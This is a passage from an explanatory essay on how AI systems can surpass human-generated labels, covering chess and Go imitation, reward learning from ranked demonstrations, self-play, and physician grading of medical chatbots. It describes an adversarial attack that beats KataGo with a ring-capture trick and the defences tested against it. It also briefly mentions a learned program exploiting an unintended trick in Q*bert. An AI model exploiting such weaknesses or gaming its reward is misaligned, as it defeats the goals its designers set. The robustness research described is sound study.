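Both players blunder more than half the time, but the good move is still the most common one overall. A low temperature therefore works like a majority vote among the players, removing blunders that few of them share and making common ones more frequent. Zhang and colleagues proved that the method also works with a single player who knows the best move but sometimes moves at random.

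### Where the gains came from

Zhang and colleagues examined where low temperature mattered most, using 100 games that the network capped at 1000 played at low temperature against the weakest Stockfish level. For each move the network made, they drew 100 alternatives from it at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. The low temperature raised the average chance from 37.8% to 39.95%. It made little difference in many positions but added more than five percentage points in some. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. This pattern makes sense if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders.

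Zhang and colleagues think the network capped at 1500 failed because its training games lacked diversity. Players rated 1000 may play like 1500-rated players who make extra random mistakes, but players rated 1500 do not play like 2000-rated players with random mistakes. Players' choices did become less varied as the cap rose, in positions that occurred often enough to compare. Those positions were mostly in openings and endgames, because almost every position in the middle of a game is unique.

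The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but limited. Zhang and colleagues compared only three caps, and skill and diversity changed together. The results would look the same if a small network that reads only lists of moves cannot play much better than 1500. A simulation with artificial data supports their explanation more directly. In it, a model surpassed the best of five simulated experts when the experts' errors varied widely and the temperature was low.

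Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea from chess moves to facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They trained a language model on paragraphs about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts'.

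Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote among them can fail. A model can still surpass every source if people write more about the subjects they know. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so most of what the model reads about law is sound. In a second experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mainly about those, and with enough experts the model was almost perfectly accurate. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that every source is equally likely to answer any question. Without that assumption, a model can beat its best source even at a temperature of 1. Something similar may happen in chess, since players who specialise in an opening reach its positions more often.

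The hardest test required a model to combine two facts when no single expert knew both. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. All these experts were programs whose knowledge and errors the researchers controlled, so the experiments show what is possible but not how often human writing meets the same conditions.

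### Imitators that did not pass their teachers

AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, began with a network that imitated strong amateurs. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained this network on 28.4 million positions from online games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan (*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, 2016). It predicted the human move 57.0% of the time in new games, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from other groups.

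This network was much weaker than the finished program, with an Elo rating of 1517 when it played without looking ahead. Elo is an older rating system on which Glicko-2 builds, and Silver and colleagues anchored their scale to Fan Hui's rating of 2908. The network ranked above Pachi (1298), a program that had reached 2 dan online, but below Crazy Stone (1929), which had reached 6 dan. It won only 8% of its games against Crazy Stone. Imitating players of 6 dan and above therefore produced a player well below 6 dan. The full AlphaGo also searched ahead and learned from self-play, so its victory over Fan Hui does not show how well imitation works alone.

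Small gains in predicting moves made the network much stronger. Silver and colleagues tested the smallest and largest of three versions of the network against the middle one. The smallest predicted 54.6% of moves and won 36% of its games, while the largest predicted 55.9% and won 67%.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built the chess program Maia to predict human moves, including bad ones. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Maia plays the move it predicts is most likely, without looking ahead. The versions correctly predicted about 51% to 53% of moves by players close to their own level. Stockfish matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and Leela, a program that learns from self-play, matched at most 46%.

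Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* says that each version plays above the level of the players it learned from, and compares Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out. Lichess ratings support the claim for the weakest version, which has had a rapid rating of 1510, but not for the strongest, whose profile has shown a rapid rating of only 1751.

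| Network | Learned from | Best accuracy at predicting moves | Strength without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | Chess players rated 1100–1199 | 50.8% | 1510 |
| Maia 1900 | Chess players rated 1900–1999 | 52.9% | 1751 |
| AlphaGo's first network | Go players of 6–9 dan | 57.0% | Between programs of 2 and 6 dan |

Each of these ratings was taken at a single time, and people may have learned to exploit programs that repeat themselves. Still, the pattern resembles Zhang and colleagues' results. Programs that imitated weak amateurs played much better than those amateurs, but programs that imitated stronger players did no better than their teachers, or did worse.

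One likely reason is that strong players calculate several moves ahead, which a network that picks its move at once can only partly reproduce. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes another reason in chess networks trained to copy a program that searches. The copy makes mistakes that the original would not, so it reaches positions that were rare in its training games. The same could happen to a network that copies strong humans.

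Adding search can close the gap. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a program called Allie on 91 million human games, without any self-play. Allie learned to predict the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who would win. It used these predictions to search possible continuations, and searched more in positions where it predicted a person would think longer. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie with search was almost evenly matched, and it did much better than the versions without search. Its training games included players of that strength, so it matched the strongest players it learned from but did not clearly surpass them.

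Newer networks predict human moves more accurately. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 55.9% for Allie and 51.6% for the original Maia on the same positions. They also trained the same network design on self-play games instead of human ones, and this version added more than 100 Elo points to Leela, which was already far stronger than any person. Whether such a network plays like a person or better than one largely depends on which games, and therefore which labels, it is trained on.

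### Learning what the players are trying to do

A program could also infer the players' goal and pursue it more effectively than they do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour, but it usually looks for one that makes the demonstrations seem nearly perfect, so a program that pursues that goal repeats their faults. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with T-REX, a method that learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best.

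T-REX works in two steps. First, a network learns to give each moment of play a reward, so that better demonstrations have higher totals. If it gives two demonstrations totals of *R*₁ and *R*₂, it predicts that the second is better with probability

exp(*R*₂) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

If the rewards in one demonstration total 1 and those in another total 2, for example, the predicted chance that the second is better is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the rankings. A second program then learns by trial and error to collect as much of this reward as possible. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, better demonstrations clear more bricks. The network learned to reward screens with fewer bricks, and the second program could then clear more than any demonstrator had.

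Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations by partly trained programs for each of eight Atari video games. They ranked the demonstrations by their true scores but hid the score display from the reward network. The table shows T-REX's average score over 30 games for the best of three training runs, which somewhat overstates the method's typical performance.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
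| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In Space Invaders, the reward network gave its highest reward to a screen on which the player had destroyed every alien, something no demonstrator had done. This is good evidence that the network had learned something about the goal.

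Other successes are harder to interpret. In Q*bert, the learned reward was a poor predictor of the scores of better play, but the program found that it could repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in no demonstration. In Pong, the reward network learned to give higher rewards to long games without a decisive result, and the program still lost on average.

T-REX also failed in some tasks. It scored 0 in Hero, a maze game with several objectives. When Brown and colleagues trained it on demonstrations from novice human players, it beat the best novice in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. But it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, where the best novice scored 1,360. Both games involve mazes and competing objectives. A simulated four-legged robot trained with T-REX covered 7 units of distance, compared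 with 55 in the best demonstration.

T-REX surpassed the demonstrators, but its rankings in these tests came from the games' own scores, so they were correct. Brown and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, in which online workers watched pairs of videos and judged which player did better. The most common of six answers was right for only 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, a racing game where the workers were least accurate, it scored almost nothing.

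The method also needs demonstrations of clearly different quality, because a ranking of equally good players gives little information. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) found a similar limit in a method that estimates demonstrators' skill. On a scale from 0 to 1, the skill estimates were off by less than 0.004 when skill ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. When all the demonstrators were between 0.05 and 0.15, most estimates were off by about 0.1, the width of the whole range.

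### Which human errors remain

Choosing the most likely move avoids a blunder only if another move is more popular, and Maia's predictions show that often none is. When a person made a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen where an opponent could take it for nothing, Maia predicted the exact move more than 25% of the time (University of Toronto CSSLab, 2020). Maia plays the move it predicts, so in those positions it would make the same mistake. Some players at that level would avoid it, so the imitator can be worse there than the average player it learned from.

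Maia's success at predicting weak players' blunders shows that players of similar strength share many of their mistakes, since random blunders would be unpredictable. More games from the same players would therefore not remove these shared mistakes.

Imitation also has trouble with good moves that people rarely play. A low temperature suppresses uncommon moves, good or bad, so the model will choose a popular mediocre move over a strong one that only one player in ten finds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging out errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

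In these experiments, imitation alone produced play a few hundred points above that of weak amateurs, but it did not surpass strong players. Going further requires information about which moves work, as well as which moves people choose. T-REX got some of this information from rankings, and a program that plays against itself gets it from the result of every game.

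## How did self-play replace human labels in games?

In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their checkers around a board, and landing on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, compared two backgammon programs he had written. Neurogammon learned from experts' moves in recorded games, while TD-Gammon learned from the results of games it played against itself.

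Neurogammon won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad, but it played only at a strong intermediate level. Tesauro thought expert opinion was an unreliable target for a program, because experts had come to reject many beliefs that nearly all of them once held. A network trained on experts' moves would also learn shared errors of this kind.

### Learning from the next estimate

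TD-Gammon's network estimates each side's chances of winning from a position. The program plays both sides, using these estimates to score every legal move and choose the best one. Its first games were random and often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play.

The result arrives only at the end of a game, and it does not show which moves were responsible. Temporal-difference learning deals with this by using each new estimate to correct the earlier ones:

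correction = α × λⁿ × (new estimate − previous estimate)

Here α is a small learning rate, and *n* is how many moves earlier the corrected estimate was made than the previous estimate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades.

Suppose the program gives White a 50% chance of winning, then 55% after the next move, then 75% after another. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the last change of 20 points raises the 55% estimate by 2 points and the 50% estimate by 1. (These figures assume the program stores a separate estimate for each position. TD-Gammon instead adjusts the weights of a network, so its estimates for similar positions change too.) After the final move, the program uses the actual result, 100% or 0%, in place of a new estimate. Over many games, information about who won spreads back from the last moves towards the opening.

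In Tesauro's early experiments with TD-Gammon, the network received only the number of checkers at each place on the board. After 200,000 games against itself, it played about as well as Neurogammon, which had learned from experts' moves and also had hand-designed inputs for important expert concepts. When Tesauro gave the self-taught network those inputs too, it played much better than Neurogammon. The experts' moves had probably held Neurogammon back, although the two programs also had different amounts of training, and later versions of TD-Gammon searched a little way ahead.

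TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three of the world's leading players. Version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Luck with the dice strongly affects results over a few dozen games, so Tesauro also relied on experts' analysis of individual moves. Kit Woolsey, then ranked among the world's top players, considered TD-Gammon's judgment of complex positions "far better than mine", but found it weaker in some technical endings.

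TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a checker exposed to try to build a strong position. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rearmost checkers above slotting. A few top players tried splitting and won tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from competition.

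A panel of experts would have missed some of these improvements. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, made a natural-looking move that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon chose a different move, which it estimated was better by nearly a tenth of a point.

That analysis was a "rollout", in which the program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls. A rollout relies partly on the program's own evaluations, but it also counts the results of finished games, so using one to check TD-Gammon's advice is less circular than it may look. Tesauro reports that rollouts were reliable for most ordinary positions even when the program playing them was only of intermediate strength.

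### Search as a source of better labels

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules and self-play alone. It added search to the training loop, so that the network learned from better moves than it would have picked unaided. The loop works as follows:

1. The network looks at a position, gives each move a probability, and predicts the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).
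2. A search uses these predictions to explore 1,600 possible continuations, and counts how often it tried each move.
3. The program plays a move that the search tried often, and the game continues in this way until the rules decide a winner.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's counts, and its predicted result towards the actual one.
5. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current best, it takes over and generates the next games.

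Apart from a small penalty that limits overfitting, the quantity that training minimises has one part for each kind of label:

loss = (result − predicted result)² − sum over moves of (search's share × log of network's probability)

The search has to divide its effort between moves that the network likes and moves that have turned out well so far. At each step it follows the move with the highest score:

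score = average value so far + *c* × network's probability × √(total tries) / (1 + tries of this move)

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%. After 40 tries, the search has followed A 30 times with an average value of −0.2, and B 10 times with an average value of 0.3. If the constant *c* is 1, A scores −0.04 and B scores 0.41, so the search tries B next. If B continues to do well, it will end up with most of the tries, and the network will learn to give B a higher probability than A.

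The values in this search come from the same network, but from positions further into the game, which are often easier to judge. The final result keeps those judgements tied to the rules of Go. A majority vote, by contrast, can only select among answers that the annotators have already given. (Some proposed training schemes for general AI copy this loop.)

### Better play, worse predictions

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server. They tested how often each network's favourite move matched the one that a professional had played:

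| Network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| Self-play for 3 days | 49.0% |
| Larger network, self-play for 40 days | 51.3% |

The network trained on human games was best at predicting professionals' moves. But the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, which started from random play, was beating that network within 24 hours and became a much stronger player.

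Agreement with experts was no longer a good measure of skill, because a stronger program's improvements on their moves count as errors. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. Low agreement doesn't indicate strength either, since the larger self-play network agreed with professionals more often than the smaller one.

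The comparison shows that self-play can produce a better player than human games can, but it does not isolate the effect of label quality. The human games came from amateurs and were fixed in number, while AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games in three days. In the paper's data, the three-day self-play network also predicted the winners of professional games with a smaller error than the human-trained network (0.177 against 0.207), although one sentence in the paper's text reports the opposite.

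Silver and colleagues used Elo ratings to compare the larger AlphaGo Zero with earlier programs. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Human games in training? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes, at the start | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes, at the start | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

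In 2016, AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. Training without human games does not explain the whole margin, because AlphaGo Zero also had a stronger network design. When Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on identical data, AlphaGo Zero's rated about 1,200 Elo points higher than AlphaGo Lee's.

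AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same network design and learning method but began by training on human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and the larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. Master also used hand-designed inputs, so this result does not isolate the effect of human labels, but it does show that a program trained without them could beat one trained with them.

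The finished program still depended on search, as the last row of the table shows. Without search, its rating fell by more than 2,100 points, to slightly below that of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It outperformed the chess program Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

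### The errors that remain

Beating every available opponent does not show how far a program is from perfect play, but chess endgames offer a way to measure this. Computers have worked out the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces and stored the answers in tables, which provide a reference standard that contains no human opinion. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that a program that looks up these answers plays perfectly, whereas an ordinary chess engine's strong moves are usually not guaranteed to be correct.

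Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They compared a strong network with one from very early in training, each with and without a search of 400 continuations. Adding up their results for six kinds of four-piece ending, about 20.6 million positions in all, gives these error rates:

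| Network | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

These figures show why search makes a good teacher. The early network chose wrongly in one position in ten, but with search it chose wrongly in about one in 120. A network that learned to match those searched moves would make far fewer mistakes than before, and could then guide a better search. (The benefit may be unusually large here, because with four pieces left the search can often reach the end of the game.)

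The strong network with search made 714 mistakes, about one in 29,000 positions. Without search, the network tended to make more mistakes in rare types of position. Search occasionally led to a worse move. In one position the network's first choice won, but searches of up to 1,600 continuations chose a move that only drew. The program settled on the winning move after about 2,700 continuations.

Some of the errors are ones that people seldom make. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested both engines' networks without search on endings with three to five pieces. Each network made mistakes in 1% to 2% of positions overall. With a king, queen and rook against a king and pawn, Stockfish's network made mistakes in only 0.26% of winning positions. But in 87% of those mistakes, the pawn was under attack, and human players rarely miss a chance to capture an opponent's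 last pawn. Adding a small search removed most of the mistakes in the four endings where the researchers tried it.

Go is harder to solve, but exact solutions exist for some endgame puzzles in which the board divides into separate small battles. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on 22 such puzzles, each with a winning margin of half a point. KataGo found a correct move in 58% of them without search and 74% with a small search. Larger searches helped at first, then made the results worse. In one puzzle, KataGo gave winning and losing moves almost equally high ratings, so it could not reliably distinguish them even with more search.

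Husna and Müller also had KataGo play against the exact solver from easier positions that KataGo could win with perfect play. It won 90.8% of the games in one set of positions and all of them in another. Mathematicians designed the original puzzles to be difficult, so these results are weak evidence of how often KataGo errs in ordinary games. They do show that a program far stronger than any person can lose a winning position in a simplified endgame.

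A small research program trained like AlphaZero fell much further short of perfect play. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested it on Connect Four, which computers have solved. It matched the solver on 78.5% of moves, and none of its 60 games was flawless. The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so some of these mismatches may not have changed the result.

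Self-play produced better labels than humans had, but the solver's exact answers were more accurate still. When Kong and colleagues added the solver's best moves to the training labels, the match rate rose to 84.9%. The gain was greater in Chomp, in which players take bites from a rectangular grid and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. On a 10 × 11 board, self-play alone matched the solver on 47.4% of moves, while the version also trained on the solver's labels played all 60 games perfectly.

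### Beaten by a weak opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found the largest known weakness in a superhuman game program by deliberately searching for one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained an attacker to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker played only against KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

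The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at a search setting where KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

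People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The researcher also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

A single rating does not show a weakness like this. Under Elo, if KataGo beats amateurs and the attacker beats KataGo, the attacker should beat amateurs. A rating also reflects only the opponents a program has faced, and KataGo's usual opponents did not play like the attacker.

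Self-play probably explains why KataGo never learned to defend itself. Both players in a self-play game use the same network. If the network doesn't recognize that a ring of stones is in danger, neither player will attack it, and the game's result will not expose the mistake. Tesauro warned in 1995 that self-play in a game without dice might cover only a narrow range of positions and produce a terrible strategy that still worked against itself. In backgammon, the dice force both players into positions they would not have chosen.

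*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already adopted the first, starting a small share of its self-play games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from positions with vulnerable rings. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the usual design caused the weakness.

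The original attack rarely beat any of the three defended programs. The researchers then trained new attackers against each of them, and measured how often these won when the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice on vulnerable positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

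All three attackers used variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues say people find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but the programs did not apply what they had learned from one to the next. Another attacker found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of games against a late 2023 version of KataGo, though at a much lower search setting.

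The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, one newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took little compute compared with finding a new one, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much wider range of attacks might eventually work. The vision transformer's failure suggests that the usual network design was not the cause, which leaves self-play as a likely cause, though they have not proved it.

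### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also learn from a superhuman program's strengths. Backgammon players did so by copying TD-Gammon's moves and seeing whether they won. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead developed a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero's network. They looked for concepts that may go beyond existing human knowledge and chose positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and became better at solving them.

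Four players are too few to show how widely such teaching would work, and solving selected positions is easier than using a new idea in a tournament. Still, the result suggests that human experts can learn from examples some of what AlphaZero learned without human labels, which they had not found from their own games.

### What medicine lacks

Self-play worked in these games because the rules are exact, a computer can simulate play with little computation, and every finished game has a clear result. AlphaGo Zero needed all three. It used the rules to work out what each move would lead to, played millions of games, and learned from who won.

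Medicine has no exact rules of this kind. Nobody can calculate what will happen to a particular patient after each possible treatment, as a Go program can calculate the board after each possible move. A model that reads a scan can therefore spend longer on the image, but it cannot search for a better label by simulating how the case would develop.

Medicine's lack of a fast simulator is just as serious. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, while it took about two years of follow-up to learn the outcomes for roughly 106,000 women in the Swedish breast-screening trial. Doctors also cannot return a patient to an earlier state to try another treatment, the way a program can return to a position and try another move. Tesauro foresaw that programs used outside games might have only a fixed amount of historical data to learn from.

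Clear results, such as deaths, are available for some patients, but they come slowly and depend on the treatment given.

If researchers built a simulator of patients, a program could practise on it millions of times, but it would learn the assumptions about disease made by the simulator's designers. If those assumptions were wrong, every simulated patient would repeat the error, and the program's results in the simulator would not reveal it.

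## Can physicians still grade medical language models?

A chatbot's medical advice is harder to score than a reading of a scan, which can be checked against a biopsy. A parent's question about a feverish child has many acceptable answers, and no test shows which is best. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, therefore relies on physicians to define what a good answer contains. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations, which come with about 48,000 grading criteria.

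A criterion is a statement that an answer either meets or does not, such as "advises seeing a doctor today". Each is worth between −10 and 10 points:

score = (points from the criteria the answer meets) / (most points it could earn)

Suppose the criteria for the feverish child are advising urgent care (10 points), asking the child's age (6 points) and recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children (−8 points). An answer that advises both urgent care and aspirin scores (10 − 8) / 16 = 12.5%. This example has only three criteria, but *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied HealthBench to Google's AI-written search summaries, counted a median of 12 per answer.

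Physicians wrote the criteria, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 applies them. It takes the conversation and the answer as input and marks each criterion as met or not met.

### Checking the grading model

To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians agreed with each other between 55% and 75% of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with them at rates in the same range. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 did at least as well as the average physician in five of the seven topics and was never in the bottom third.

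By the earlier agreement formula, GPT-4.1 would be about as accurate a grader as a typical physician, unless it shares the physicians' errors.

The check covered only 34 criteria shared by many conversations. Most criteria belong to a single conversation (85% of those in *Does the Citation Matter?*), and GPT-4.1 could be better or worse at applying them. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, guards against this by also reporting a model's rank under a second grader when the first grader and the model come from the same developer.

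### When physicians could no longer improve the answers

OpenAI also had physicians write answers, and those who worked unaided scored lowest. Physicians who edited answers from September 2024 models improved them, but by April 2025 they could not improve on the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3.

This does not show that the models had better medical judgement. Physicians rarely write chat-style replies, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the scoring rewards thoroughness because an answer earns points for each expected item it mentions. Even the best model, o3, scored only 60% on the physicians' criteria. Noticing that an answer lacks a warning is easier than writing an answer that includes every warning, so physicians may be able to grade answers they could not have written.

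However, the criteria include only what the physicians who wrote them thought of. A model gets no points for correct advice they did not anticipate, and it may get points for repeating a mistake that physicians commonly make.

### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the judgements that OpenAI had collected from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each made up of one conversation, one answer and one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. That implies more agreement than the 55–75% above, probably because that range comes from a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was only about 0.36. If every case has one right answer, at least 11% of the judgements were wrong.

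Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the judgements by source:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| How strict or lenient each physician is | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician is applying | 15.8% |
| The single case | 81.8% |

The last figure includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers, since one answer may clearly meet a criterion that another clearly fails. A rough calculation separates the two. For yes-or-no judgements, the variance within cases is half the rate at which two physicians differ, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up about 60% of the variance, and differences in physicians' strictness explain only about 4% of that disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage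 points.

Missing information affects physicians' agreement more. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the question lacked context or was unclearly worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. When the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed on only 13.4%, perhaps because they agreed that a good answer should state the uncertainty. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test of the same kind, found that physicians often split over plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

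Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Nothing else that Borgohain and Mariathas tried, including the medical specialty and the wording of the criteria, explained much more.

### Would more graders help?

About 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements are ties. A third physician would break a tie, but not very reliably. If 60% of all physicians would say that an answer meets a criterion, a panel of three would reach that verdict by majority vote 65% of the time, and a panel of nine 73%.

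How much a larger panel helps depends on why its members disagree. Extra votes average out the noise if a physician would judge the same case differently on another day, but they only measure the split more precisely if physicians hold lasting views that conflict. The HealthBench data cannot distinguish noise from lasting disagreement, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas consider repeat grading the most urgent next step. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined atypical breast biopsies matched their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time, which suggests that the noise could be substantial.

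Replacing the strictest and most lenient graders would do little to reduce disagreement, because differences in strictness explain so little of it. Giving graders the missing context is more promising, though the effect is likely to be modest. For comparing two models' average scores, grading more conversations may be a better use of physicians' time than collecting more votes on each one, because independent errors largely cancel over thousands of cases. Neither more votes nor adjudication would remove an error that all the physicians share.

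### Correcting a test with faulty answers

Physicians can calculate the answers to some medical questions. For example, they use CURB-65, a score for the severity of pneumonia, to help decide whom to admit to hospital. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can find the relevant facts in a patient's notes and use them to calculate one of 55 scores and formulas. It used GPT-4 to extract the facts and computer scripts to calculate the answers, so many of its labels depend on a model that newer ones outperform.

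Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the 1,047 test labels in three stages:

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each label and the working behind it five times, using web search to look up the scoring rules. At least four of the five runs flagged 279 labels (26.6%) as wrong.
2. The same model then calculated each answer afresh, again five times, without access to the old label. The runs agreed well enough to give new labels for 887 questions. Of these, 220 differed from the old label by more than 5%, and another 66 stated that the notes did not allow an answer. At least 27% of the test's labels were therefore probably faulty.
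3. Three physicians worked out 50 of the most disputed answers, one physician to each question, in most cases without seeing either label. The new label matched the physician's answer on 37 questions and the old label on 10.

Some errors were simple. GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin in one patient's notes, and a script counted one part of a coma score twice. Another question required a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

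The physicians' answers also exposed errors in the new labels. Where Gemini had consistently misread a scoring rule, Ye and colleagues corrected its labels on questions the physicians had not reviewed. Agreement among the five runs could not have revealed the misreading, because runs of the same model can share it. The physicians may have made mistakes too, and because only one physician answered each question, no other physician could catch them.

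Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old labels in February 2026, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones. But most of the corrected labels still came from Gemini, so a model that makes the same mistakes as Gemini would score too high, which makes the size of the increase less certain than its direction.

Faulty labels also affected training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for answers that matched the old labels and the other for answers that matched the new ones. Both began at 28% accuracy on the 50 questions that physicians had answered. The copy trained on old labels reached 38.4%, and the one trained on new labels reached 51.9%. Both did better than the old labels, which were right on only 20% of those questions. But Ye and colleagues had picked questions on which the old labels were especially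 doubtful, so this does not show that the copy trained on old labels was more accurate than those labels overall.

### Tests with a known diagnosis

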